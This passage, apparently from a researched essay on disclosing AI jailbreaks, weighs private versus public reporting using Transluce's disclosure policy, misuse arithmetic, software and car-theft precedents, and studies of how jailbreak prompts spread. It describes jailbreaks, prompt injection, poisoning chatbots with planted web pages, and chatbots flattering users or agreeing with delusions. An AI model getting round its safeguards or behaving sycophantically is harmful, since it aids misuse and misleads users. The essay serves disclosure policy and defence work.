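Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how one group of testers handles these choices. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, adopted the policy on 27 August 2026. It designed the policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum. Under requirement 5.4 of that standard, evaluators must publish a disclosure policy and follow it.

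The policy divides flaws into two classes. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible and pass three tests:

- People widely agree that it is undesirable, and somebody can define it clearly.
- Malicious people could use it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would give them meaningful uplift, meaning an ability they wouldn't otherwise have.
- A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

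This class includes ordinary software bugs and the few safeguard failures that Transluce considers most severe, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most other bad behaviour by a model, such as flattering or manipulating users and producing hate speech, counts as a behavioural flaw.

Transluce generally reports a security vulnerability to the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other companies whose models could have the same weakness.

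For a behavioural flaw, Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer any warning. It considers whether a specific fix is feasible or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem, whether the developer is likely to fix it before disclosure, and whether secrecy would make the public safer. Suppose a chatbot agrees with whatever its users say, including their delusions. Engineers can't patch this in 60 days, and criminals gain very little from hearing about it. Secrecy would mostly help the company, because a worried family who knew about the flaw could switch to another chatbot.

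Some of Transluce's own examples fit less clearly into one of the classes. Transluce lists the sexual grooming of minors and extremism as behavioural flaws, but a groomer or an extremist recruiter could deliberately exploit a model that helps with either. Transluce can still warn the developer first in such cases, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

The policy has five exceptions, and the one for information hazards matters most for jailbreaks. Transluce may withhold anything if publishing it would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a chemical weapon, especially if the model is open-weight and nobody can patch it. It may also give the developer more detail than it gives the public. Even after the 60-day limit, the public might therefore learn only that the safeguard failed, without seeing the prompt.

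Another exception lets Transluce hold back some of its prompts to test a company's fix. If it published them all, the company could block those exact prompts and appear to have solved the problem. This is a good reason for partial disclosure even when the prompts are harmless.

Transluce may also skip the warning if a company has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives companies a reason to behave better, but the people harmed by an unfixed jailbreak had no say in how the company treats researchers. If a jailbreak is dangerous, Transluce would do better to warn the company anyway and publish its complaint about the company's conduct.

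The fourth exception covers binding agreements. If Transluce signs an NDA to get special access to a model, the NDA may override the policy, and Transluce promises only to follow the policy's spirit as far as it can. A company could therefore offer access on the condition that Transluce not disclose what it finds. The last exception allows Transluce to remove sensitive personal information.

The policy has a gap for universal jailbreaks of open-weight models. They may fail the third test for a security vulnerability, because no fix for downloaded copies is feasible. Read strictly, the policy would then leave one of the most dangerous kinds of jailbreak to case-by-case judgment. The information-hazard exception probably prevents the worst outcome, but Transluce isn't required to use it.

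### When waiting pays

A simple calculation shows when a delay reduces harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that people misuse a jailbreak once a day while it is private and 20 times a day once the prompt is public. Suppose also that a company takes 90 days to fix a jailbreak reported privately, but only seven days to fix a public one.

The private report leads to 90 misuses and publication to 140, so waiting is better even though the fix takes almost 13 times as long. Publication would lead to fewer misuses only if it brought a fix in less than 4.5 days, because 20 misuses a day for 4.5 days also makes 90. In general, if publication multiplies the daily rate of misuse by 20, it reduces total misuse only if the fix arrives more than 20 times as fast.

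The table adds a 30-day deadline and the option of publishing only the result. The assumptions are that publishing only the result doubles misuse to two cases a day, because a few specialists work out the method, and that the company reacts as fast as it would to a published prompt.

| What the researcher does | Day of the fix | Total misuses |
|---|---|---|
| Reports privately with no deadline | 90 | 90 |
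| Publishes the prompt at once | 7 | 140 |
| Reports privately with a 30-day deadline, which the company meets | 30 | 30 |
| Sets the same deadline, then publishes the prompt when the company misses it | 37 | 170 |
| Sets the same deadline, then publishes only the result when the company misses it | 37 | 44 |
| Reports privately and publishes the result at once | 7 | 14 |

A deadline that the company meets cuts the total harm from 90 to 30. Publishing the prompt at once would do better only if it brought a fix within a day and a half. But if the company misses the deadline, carrying out a threat to publish the prompt does a lot of harm. With these figures, the threat is better than having no deadline only if companies meet the deadline more than about 57% of the time. Publishing the result instead does much less harm, so a threat to do that is easier to believe when the jailbreak is dangerous.

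The bottom row looks best, but that depends heavily on the assumption that a result alone gets a fix in a week. If the fix took more than 15 days, the private report with a successful 30-day deadline would be better.

The answer also changes if attackers already have the jailbreak. If they misuse it ten times a day before publication, a 90-day private fix would allow 900 misuses, while publishing the prompt would allow 140. Pliny describes roughly this situation. Publishing only the result would still be better than publishing the prompt if it led to a fix as quickly. The calculation also counts every misuse equally, although helping somebody make nerve gas is far worse than producing a rude song. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, even a small rise in misuse could outweigh the benefit of a much faster fix.

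Economists have studied the same problem for ordinary software. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modelled a planner who acts for the public and a company that wants to limit its own costs. The planner decides how long to keep a flaw private, and the company then decides when to release a patch. They found that the company typically patches later than is best for society, so the planner should shorten the private period to make it patch sooner. Sometimes the company then releases the patch exactly when the period ends. A longer period didn't always produce a better patch, which weakens a common excuse for delay.

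Arora and colleagues also considered users who can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off a faulty feature. This gives the planner more leverage, so the private period should be shorter. However, this can increase total harm, because users who can protect themselves leave the others worse off. Most people harmed by jailbreaks can't protect themselves. The model therefore supports firm deadlines for AI companies, but probably not very short ones that end with the release of a working prompt.

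### When no fix lasts

A deadline is much less useful if the company can't fix the problem. In *Safeguards in 2025+*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute said that it will probably be too hard to prevent jailbreaks forever, so he or his colleagues would instead try to respond quickly to each one people found. According to ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025), the National Cyber Security Centre warned that companies may never fully stop prompt injection, a related attack in which somebody hides instructions in material that a model reads.

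Google makes a similar argument against disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. It says that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and relies on the reporting buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons, which let them complain about a single answer, but found no way to describe a jailbreak method.

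A company may be able to block one family of jailbreaks within days and still have no idea how to stop the next. Its ability to block each new family is enough to justify a programme for receiving reports, but not the release of prompts on a fixed date, since the general weakness will still be there.

If no fix exists, the figures above give 365 misuses a year while the prompt is private and 7,300 once it is public, so on that measure it is never better to publish the prompt. But if researchers had to wait for a fix before saying anything, they could never report the problem, and the company would benefit from failing to fix it. The sensible course is to set a date for publishing the result whether or not there is a fix, and to release a dangerous prompt only after outside testers have tried and failed to make it work again by rewording it. Even without a fix, the company can switch off a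 feature, restrict who may use the model or withdraw the model.

### Objections from both sides

Supporters of full openness object that a delay helps the company sell its product. This objection is stronger for AI than for ordinary software because companies replace their models so often. After 60 or 90 days, a company may truthfully say that the finding concerns an old model. Announcing immediately that a flaw exists answers much of this objection, provided the announcement names the model.

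They also point out that a company can dismiss a result that nobody outside can reproduce, as Intel did with Ferguson's. A clearinghouse could vouch for the result, but people might not trust it if the companies were paying for its bounties. Publishing its grading standard and statistics would make favouritism easier to spot. Until one exists, researchers have to rely on journalists and government testers, who can check only a few claims.

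People who favour restraint worry that even a bare announcement can help attackers, as Bostrom warned, because some may find the jailbreak before the company fixes it. For weapons-related jailbreaks, this risk is a good reason to announce nothing until the company has fixed the problem or a short deadline has passed, and to leave out the kind of technique even then. It hardly justifies hiding the fact that a chatbot gives teenagers bad advice.

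They can also object that coordination spreads the prompt. A report sent to a dozen companies, several databases and a few government agencies has many more chances to leak than one sent to a single company. Researchers could reduce this risk by sending the full prompt only to companies whose models they have reason to think are vulnerable, and a general warning to everyone else.

People who want to keep jailbreak prompts secret also need a reporting system that researchers are willing to use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market.

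Someone making a video for a mass audience can delay and limit disclosure fairly easily. They can report the jailbreak, film the model's failure while the jailbreak still works, and leave the prompt out of the video, where viewers would still see the model fail. The main drawback is that a rival may post first during the wait, though publishing a hash of the prompt on the day of the report would help settle who had it first.

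## Does publicity speed up fixes?

The calculation in favour of delay assumed that publicity cuts the time a company takes to fix a jailbreak from 90 days to seven. No one has measured this for jailbreaks. Economists have measured it for ordinary software and found that publicity sped up fixes, but by much less.

### How software makers responded to publication

Ashish Arora and Rahul Telang, who helped build the economic model of disclosure deadlines, also studied how quickly software makers released patches in practice. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), they combined records of flaws from the early 2000s held by CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They tracked how long each maker took to release a patch and whether the flaw became public in the meantime. They estimated that disclosure made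 a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day.

Makers also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source developers were faster than companies that kept their code secret. Makers were slower when somebody other than CERT had published the flaw. CERT's warnings were probably harder to dismiss than a stranger's post. If AI companies behave the same way, an announcement from a government institute may get a faster fix than a video from an unknown presenter.

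If the chance of a patch is the same every day, multiplying that chance by two and a half cuts the average wait from 90 days to 36. At the invented misuse rates in the earlier calculation, publishing only the result would then lead to 72 misuses, slightly fewer than the 90 from a private report with no deadline, while publishing the prompt would lead to 720. A private report with a 30-day deadline that the company meets would still lead to fewer misuses than either kind of publication.

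Researchers decided which flaws to publish, so this was not an experiment, and they may have picked flaws that makers could patch easily or were about to patch anyway. Software has also changed since 2002, and a hosted chatbot is easier to update, so an AI company might react to publicity faster than a software maker did then, though publicity won't help if nobody knows how to fix the flaw.

### The threat of publication

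Arora and colleagues measured what happened after a flaw became public, while Project Zero's record mostly shows what happens when a maker knows that a flaw will be made public on a fixed date.

According to Google Project Zero, makers fixed about 97% of the flaws it reported within 90 days or during the 14-day grace period. That figure covers February 2015, when the team introduced the grace period, to July 2025. The table compares that period with more recent reports, counted from the team's public lists for 2025 and 2026.

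| Flaws | Number | Fixed within 90 days | Fixed up to 14 days late | Fixed later or still unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 to July 2025 | 1,927 | 1,629 (85%) | 238 (12%) | 60 (3%) |
| Reported June to December 2025 | 38 | 24 (63%) | 9 (24%) | 5 (13%) |
| Reported in 2026, with the 90 days over by 3 November | 46 | 37 (80%) | 3 (7%) | 6 (13%) |

The recent groups are small, and a few companies account for most of each, so they don't prove that makers have become slower. One of the six unfixed flaws from 2026 was only two days overdue. The other five were in Android or Google's Pixel phones, so Google evidently can't always meet the deadline that its own researchers set.

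These figures leave out flaws that the maker refused to fix. Of 376 flaws that Project Zero reported between 2019 and 2021, makers declined to fix 14, according to Schoen (2022). The team publishes such reports because it sees no reason to keep a bug secret if the maker doesn't consider it a security problem. This rule would be risky for jailbreaks, because a company might dismiss one that was dangerous.

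There is no comparison group of makers that received the same reports without a deadline. The closest substitute is Google's experience before it set deadlines, when many fixes took more than six months. The team also compared bugs in one maker's product over seven years and found that the maker had become 40% faster at fixing them. Another maker started releasing security updates twice as often. Other things also changed in those years, but the improvement is large enough that the deadlines probably caused much of it.

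Some of that speed may have come from delaying fixes for problems that other researchers reported. Project Zero acknowledges that some makers handle its reports before those that have no deadline. If every researcher set a deadline, their reports couldn't all be handled first. Project Zero expects that makers would then hire enough people to fix everything important on time. That is plausible for a large AI company, but less so for a volunteer who maintains software.

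In the great majority of these cases, the maker released a fix before any details were published, so the threat of publication was enough. By July 2025 the team had carried out the threat 95 times, publishing details of flaws for which users had no patch. The team says a patch usually arrives soon after a missed deadline, but gives no figures.

The team has named affected products early since July 2025, but the table doesn't show more makers meeting the deadline since then. This suggests that early naming alone isn't enough to hurry them. But it is a very weak form of publicity. The product appears in a table on a specialist website, without any description of what an attacker could do with the flaw, and hardly any customers will see it. A video of a car losing power on a highway shows the danger and would probably reach more of them.

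### A Jeep on the highway and a tool for stealing accounts

In July 2015 the magazine Wired published a video in which two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a reporter was driving it. They operated the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers, then cut the engine while he was on a highway.

The carmaker, Fiat Chrysler, had long known about the weakness. An outside tester had found it in January 2014, according to the chronology that the company's American arm, FCA US (2015), gave to the regulator. Somebody had left a communications port open by accident, so the car's radio accepted commands from strangers. Wired reported that Miller and Valasek had been sharing their research with the company for nearly nine months. The company released a software update shortly before the video came out, but owners had to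 install it themselves or take the car to a dealer.

The company acted within days of the video. On 23 July it blocked remote access through the mobile network, which required nothing from owners, according to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine that described the measures as a response to Wired's report. The same day, the company filed a recall of about 1.4 million vehicles with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Repairs took longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2016) lists 537,305 vehicles, or 38%, as repaired by October 2015. The 2017 edition puts the share at almost 99% by July 2017.

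The patch already existed when the video came out. After the video, the company blocked the attack for everyone at once and took responsibility for getting the patch into every car, about 18 months after it first heard of the weakness. The company was also under pressure from the regulator, which had received the researchers' report on 20 July and can order a recall.

Viewers couldn't copy the attack from the video. The researchers presented the technical details at a conference in August, after the network block was in place, and still withheld a crucial part. The Jeep case is therefore the best evidence that showing a mass audience only the result of an attack can get a fast response from a company that has been slow.

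Firesheep is the best-known case of someone releasing a working attack to the public. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler published this free add-on for the Firefox browser, which let anyone on an open wireless network take over the accounts of other people on the same network. It worked on sites such as Facebook and Twitter because they encrypted a user's password but not the rest of the visit. Security researchers had been demonstrating the weakness in public since at least 2007. Butler wanted to force websites to encrypt everything. People downloaded his tool more than 100,000 times in about a day.

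Websites did move towards encryption. Microsoft offered it for whole visits to its email service Hotmail in November 2010, Facebook followed in January 2011 and Twitter in March. Users had to switch it on at first, and Facebook didn't make it the default for everyone until mid-2013. Not all of this was due to Butler's release of Firesheep. Google had already made encryption the default in Gmail in January 2010, Facebook was testing it before Firesheep appeared, and attackers had stolen large numbers of passwords in Tunisia shortly before Facebook offered it.

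A video that nobody could copy got a response in days, while a tool that anybody could use led to an optional fix months later. This doesn't show that the video was the better method, because there are only two cases and the repairs were very different. Blocking a connection on a mobile network is quick, but encrypting a site with hundreds of millions of users was a large engineering job at the time. Car makers can also be slow, as Kia was in offering a software update after videos had taught teenagers to steal its cars. Publicity can make a fix a higher priority, but the work still takes time, and if the attack is public, people can use it until the fix is ready.

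### What fixing a jailbreak involves

A company that hosts its model can respond fastest by watching for the jailbreak. Its engineers can search company records for the known prompt, flag new attempts and close the accounts of people who misuse it. This catches people who paste the prompt unchanged but may miss those who reword it.

A better fix usually involves retraining the classifier. Engineers collect examples of the jailbreak, often use a model to generate many variations, and train the classifier to block them. They then check that it doesn't block too many ordinary requests, and deploy it. Changing the model itself takes longest. New training can alter unrelated behaviour, so a company may prefer to wait until it trains the next version.

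A retrained classifier can still miss variants of a jailbreak because it learns the boundary between harmful and harmless requests from examples. If that boundary fits the examples closely, a reworded jailbreak may get through. Widening the boundary blocks more variants, but also more harmless requests.

Anthropic published figures on this trade-off in early 2025. Its new classifiers cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by about 24%. An earlier version was very hard to jailbreak but refused far too many harmless requests. On a service that receives ten million requests a day, an increase of 0.38 points means about 38,000 more refusals a day, some of them affecting people like the chemistry professor for whom Pliny jailbroke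 Claude.

A company under public pressure may be tempted to block only the exact prompt shown in a viral video. This is quick, annoys few customers and lets the company say truthfully that the prompt no longer works. But reworded versions may still work, so counting the days between the video and the patch can make publicity look more effective than it is unless someone tests those versions too.

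### Google's objection and the research on fast fixes

Google regards fixing jailbreaks as long-term work and excluded them when it launched a bounty programme offering up to $20,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google said the programme was meant to give researchers "timely, valuable rewards" for reporting security flaws and abuse, and was the wrong format for problems with what a model writes.

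An earlier experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues gave several defences a few examples of each jailbreaking strategy and had a model generate similar ones. The best defence was a classifier retrained on the generated examples. With only one original example of each strategy, it cut the success rate by a factor of more than 240 for jailbreaks of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 for variants that differed more from the examples.

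A fifteenfold reduction is still very useful, but the gap between the two numbers supports part of Google's argument. A determined attacker will look for those variants, and a completely new strategy may get past the classifier altogether.

Still, if one example is enough to start a good fix, a company that takes months to block a known jailbreak may well be slow because nobody made it a priority, and publicity can change that.

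### After public failures of AI systems

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed that he could get chatbots to repeat a lie. According to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026), he spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own website that ranked him as the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI search answers were presenting the claim as fact.

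Germain planted false information where the systems would find it. This wasn't strictly a jailbreak, because he didn't get a model to produce anything forbidden, but he showed a mass audience a working method. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said the AI companies told him they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He had heard about it from Lily Ray, a search specialist, who told him it was already widespread, and he found businesses using similar methods to influence answers about health and personal finance.

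The demonstration didn't bring an immediate fix. During the interview, the presenter searched for the best traffic cops at hula-hooping, another subject Germain had published a made-up article about, and Google's AI answer repeated his false claims. A Business Insider journalist had tried to take his hot-dog title with her own article, but her failure isn't evidence of a fix. Germain thought he kept the title mainly because other pages had repeated it, including his own BBC article, which said it was false, so exposing the lie may have helped to spread it.

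On 15 May, about three months later, Google changed its spam policy to cover "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* mentioned Germain's stunt. *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) linked the stunt to the policy change more directly.

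Google's *Latest documentation updates* calls the change a clarification, and the company says it was already enforcing the rule. The BBC report may have prompted Google to write the rule down, but the only evidence for that is the timing. The new wording sets out what website owners may not do, and it isn't evidence that Google's AI became harder to fool.

Another case from the same winter fits the embarrassment theory better. In January 2026, according to Gizmodo, Google removed some of its AI health summaries after The Guardian reported that they gave inaccurate information about liver conditions and put people at risk. Removing a few summaries is much easier than teaching a model to recognise unreliable sources, so here too the speed of the response may have depended on how much work was involved.

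Private reports can fail completely, as Barton-Cooper's email to xAI seems to have done. That doesn't prove a public demonstration would have worked better, since nobody knows whether xAI's engineers ever read the email or whether the jailbreak still works. Anthropic's classifier update during the dispute over Fable 5 doesn't settle whether publicity speeds up fixes either, because the US government was pressuring the company at the time.

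No controlled study has compared public and private reports of jailbreaks. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply with jailbreaks that do little harm. They would report every jailbreak privately on the same day, choose at random which results to announce, and check every week whether the original prompts and reworded versions still worked. They would have to include several companies, or at least very different kinds of jailbreak, because a classifier retrained to block one prompt may also block similar prompts in the other group.

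## Does publicity spread misuse?

Supporters and opponents of full disclosure mostly agree that publishing a software flaw leads to more attacks. According to *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013), supporters even rely on these attacks to push the maker to write a patch. The two sides disagree about whether a faster patch is worth the extra attacks. That depends on how many extra attacks there are, and researchers' counts differ widely.

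### Attacks on software before and after disclosure

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen software flaws on 14 honeypots, computers set up only to attract attackers. They examined the honeypots' traffic from nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws were secret at first and became public during the study, so the researchers could compare them with flaws that stayed secret.

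In a simple comparison, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. But the table behind that figure seems to treat a fall in attacks on published flaws, from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between two periods in January 2003, as a rise. Correcting the sign lowers the estimate to about 0.25. Arora and colleagues got only 0.11 when they allowed for lasting differences between flaws, a method they considered more reliable.

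Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. They attacked some flaws before anyone had published them, which accounted for 37 of the 153 cases in which a flaw was attacked during one of the nine periods. Publication probably increased attacks, but on average not by much.

Attackers also seem to have learned from the patches. They took 40 days on average to start exploiting a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when it was published with one. Jailbreaks of hosted models carry less of this risk, because a company can improve its classifier without giving anyone a copy to study.

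Bilge and Dumitras found a far larger effect. They searched records from 11 million ordinary computers running Symantec's security software and found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that malicious files had exploited before anyone disclosed them. Attackers had been using these flaws for 312 days on average, in most cases against fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the researchers recorded between 183 and 85,000 more variants of the malicious files each day.

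Counting variants measures distinct files rather than victims, and criminals can repackage one attack as many files, though Bilge and Dumitras doubted that this explained the whole increase. The choice of flaws is probably a bigger reason the two studies differ. Arora and colleagues picked theirs at random, while attackers had already found all 18 flaws in the later study worth using. If jailbreaks are similar, publishing an average one may add very little misuse, while publishing one that criminals already rely on may add a lot.

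Unlike those two studies, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared different ways of disclosing a flaw. It used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, dating from 2006 and 2007 according to a course summary from Temple University. Attacks on a flaw began sooner and spread more widely when somebody published it to everyone at once than when the maker or a security company heard first. But the attacks also ended sooner, and the total number was about the same.

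In an article for the LSE's business blog, Ransbotham and Mitra explained that attackers move on when an attack stops working, so full disclosure must also have made defenders act faster. They warned that publicity may help less when defenders are already overburdened, and that weaker and poorer people may suffer more of the harm, but they didn't conclude that telling the maker first was better.

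At best, full disclosure of a jailbreak leads to a short burst of misuse, which ends only if the fix works. If people can get around the fix by rewording the prompt, disclosure will bring misuse forward without ending it any sooner. Misuse may continue indefinitely on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Faster attacks and many more flaws

Attackers now often exploit a flaw before it is public. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimates that in 2025 the first attack came an average of seven days before the patch (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). In 2018, it came an average of 63 days after the patch (Help Net Security, *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*).

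The security firm VulnCheck uses a different measure. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that the firm added to its list of exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 23% of them on or before the day of publication. The median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. The two firms' figures differ partly because they measure from different starting points, and because a few attacks that ran secretly for months can make an average negative but barely change a median.

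Many of these dates are also unreliable. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined 3,756 flaws with a recorded date of exploitation. For 2,401 of them, the date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, and the attacks may have begun years earlier. Some of the apparent acceleration could therefore come from faster record-keeping. In their first attempt, 40% of the exploitation dates were actually days when somebody had published attack code. Anyone studying jailbreaks could easily make the same mistake by counting a popular post as misuse.

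These figures show how quickly attackers act, but not how much publicity helps them. Publicity can't have caused an attack that came before publication, though it may have attracted more attackers afterwards.

A better test is what happens when companies suddenly disclose many more flaws. Large US firms did this in 2026 after Anthropic gave them early access to its Mythos model. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared them with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which couldn't get the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures. Before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4% of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure, and that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the other group.

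Part of that fall occurs because the share shrinks if companies disclose more flaws while attackers exploit the same number. When Mosk compared the firms with large ones outside China, the number of exploited flaws did stay about the same, so there is no sign that the extra disclosures brought extra attacks. Garrity found something similar across the whole industry. In the first half of 2026, published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while flaws newly known to be exploited rose by only 10%. Both findings are early, since some attacks come to light only months or years later.

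The firms in Mosk's study were disclosing flaws in their own products, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This is good evidence for coordinated disclosure, but it doesn't show that publishing a working attack before a fix is safe. A video can also teach a beginner how to exploit a flaw, which an official notice rarely does.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

The closest parallel to a jailbreak spread by popular videos is a wave of American car thefts. Most modern cars have an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting without the right key. Many Kias and Hyundais sold in the United States before November 2021 had none, so a thief needed very little skill to start one. By 2021 teenagers in Milwaukee were stealing these cars in large numbers, and some filmed themselves driving them. In the summer of 2022, clips showing how to steal the cars spread across the country on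 TikTok and YouTube.

In the second half of 2023, insurance claims for theft of Kias and Hyundais were 11 times as high as in the first half of 2020, and eight times as high as for other brands, according to Automotive Dive, a trade publication. In February 2023 NHTSA, the road safety regulator, linked the trend to at least 14 reported crashes and eight deaths. TikTok said that the clips broke its rules and that it would remove any it found, but by then many people had seen the method.

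That month Hyundai and Kia began to offer a free software update that lets a car start only if the owner's key, or an identical copy, is in the ignition. To measure how well the update worked, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI, 2024), which insurers fund, matched insurance claims to the two companies' list of eligible cars, which showed which ones had received it.

Theft claims were 53% less frequent for updated cars than for cars without the update, according to IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*. Those claims include belongings stolen from inside cars and damage to recovered cars. Thefts of the whole car were 64% less frequent, according to ABC News' *Software upgrades for Hyundai, Kia help cut theft rates*. Owners who arranged an update may also have chosen safer places to park, so the software may not account for the whole difference.

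The fix reached cars slowly. By December 2023, ten months after it came out, only about 30% of the eligible cars in HLDI's records had it. If it prevented 53% of theft claims on those cars, it reduced claims across all eligible cars by about 16%. By mid-July 2024, two years after TikTok had spread the method across the country in a few weeks, about 60% of eligible cars had the update, which on the same assumption raises the reduction to 32%. A company that hosts a chatbot can avoid this delay, but the maker of an open-weight model is in a worse position than Kia was, because Kia knew who had bought its cars.

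### How much the videos were to blame

Automotive Dive attributes the increase in thefts to the videos, and the timing fits fairly well. Some of the cars dated from the 2011 model year, and thieves showed no special interest in them for most of the following decade. In 2021 more people knew that the cars were easy to steal, though stealing them had not become any easier. Car theft rose generally in those years, but that can't explain why claims for these two brands were so much higher than for others.

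Misuse also depended on the cars having the weakness. Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007, so Canadians who watched the same clips couldn't use the method on those cars.

However, thefts began to rise before the clips became popular nationally. Insurers' losses from thefts of these cars in Wisconsin, where Milwaukee is, were already more than 30 times as high in 2021 as in 2019. Teenagers there must have learned mostly from each other and from local posts. News reports warning owners about the weakness then spread knowledge of it further. The claims figures don't show how much each of these influences contributed. The videos probably turned a local crime wave into a national one, but they don't explain the whole elevenfold rise.

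The car clips also gave viewers a reason to steal, because they ended with a joyride that teenagers could film and post themselves. Many of the thieves were young people rather than professional criminals looking for a better technique, and they might never have stolen a car if it had looked difficult or if nobody had been watching. By contrast, lock-picking videos end with an open padlock, and there is no evidence that even the most popular ones caused a wave of burglaries.

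Some jailbreaks would appeal to people in the same way. Making a sexual image of a classmate is quick, and the maker may want to show it to friends. A jailbreak for weapons instructions is less likely to set off a craze, because the answer is only the start of a long and dangerous project. The car thefts are therefore a strong warning against broadcasting prompts for harms that are quick to carry out and easy to show off. For weapons, the main worry is the very rare viewer who is serious about making one.

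### How jailbreak prompts have spread

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of how jailbreaks spread, but it is now dated. It collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, grouped similar prompts into families, and traced each family from one place to another.

Most families of jailbreak prompts started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites that collect prompts an average of 23 days later. From September 2023, these websites carried more than three quarters of newly shared prompts. The larger families typically appeared in seven places over about 208 days, while small ones appeared in two places and lasted 42 days. The researchers suspected that people passed on the prompts that worked and soon forgot the rest.

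Some groups tried to keep their jailbreak prompts private. One family of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found that group members had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They evidently believed that publicity would get the prompts blocked. Because they knew jailbreaking well, their belief is some evidence that publicity hurts committed users of a jailbreak even while it helps beginners.

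Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, simulated which of 76 jailbreak prompts people would have picked each day, and found that a handful took turns dominating. They based the simulation on 188 archived snapshots from 2023 of a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They assumed that half the choices came from beginners, who favour whatever has the most votes, and half from experienced users, who favour whatever is gaining votes fastest.

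That result depends partly on the assumption that people pick popular prompts, which makes those prompts more popular. Votes also don't measure how often people used each prompt. Still, a video could have much the same effect as the top of that list, by steering thousands of beginners towards one working prompt.

Popularity also makes a prompt easier to catch. Piet and colleagues argue that a monitoring system may miss the first use of an effective new jailbreak, but will probably spot it soon if many people use it. They trained a detector on one month of prompts and left it unchanged, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. When they retrained it every week on prompts it had labelled itself, it missed only 0.3% over the whole period, because most popular jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to keep up.

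If the company is watching, a viral jailbreak is therefore likely to have many users for a short time, much like the attacks that Mitra and Ransbotham studied. A prompt shared only in a private group has fewer users but may work for much longer. Which does more harm depends on who the users are.

### Criminals and terrorists

The reports about Boko Haram and Russian cybercriminals indicate that serious offenders use jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Boko Haram's aims in using them are to troubleshoot weapons, design new explosive devices and plan attacks.

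Neither case shows that the offenders learned from a public post. They may have copied published prompts, bought them or worked out their own. Boko Haram's training suggests that some members would struggle to jailbreak a model without help, and a public video could give the same help to people without such an organisation. But the training also shows that an organised group can spread a method among its members without YouTube.

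To link a crime to a particular video, investigators would need something like the offender's viewing history and a conversation in which the offender pasted the video's prompt. Police sometimes have the viewing history, and AI companies often have the conversation. Even then, the offender might have found another jailbreak without the video.

### Telling curiosity from harm

Most people who try a jailbreak after watching a video probably just want to see whether it works. A company that measures harm by counting every use of the prompt will therefore overestimate it. The company also has to account for people who would otherwise have used a different jailbreak and for changes in misuse unrelated to the video.

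Suppose, with invented figures, that a company counts the following uses per day:

| | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|
| All uses of the prompt | 200 | 10,000 |
| Harmful uses of the prompt | 40 | 150 |
| Harmful uses of other jailbreaks | 500 | 450 |
| All harmful uses | 540 | 600 |

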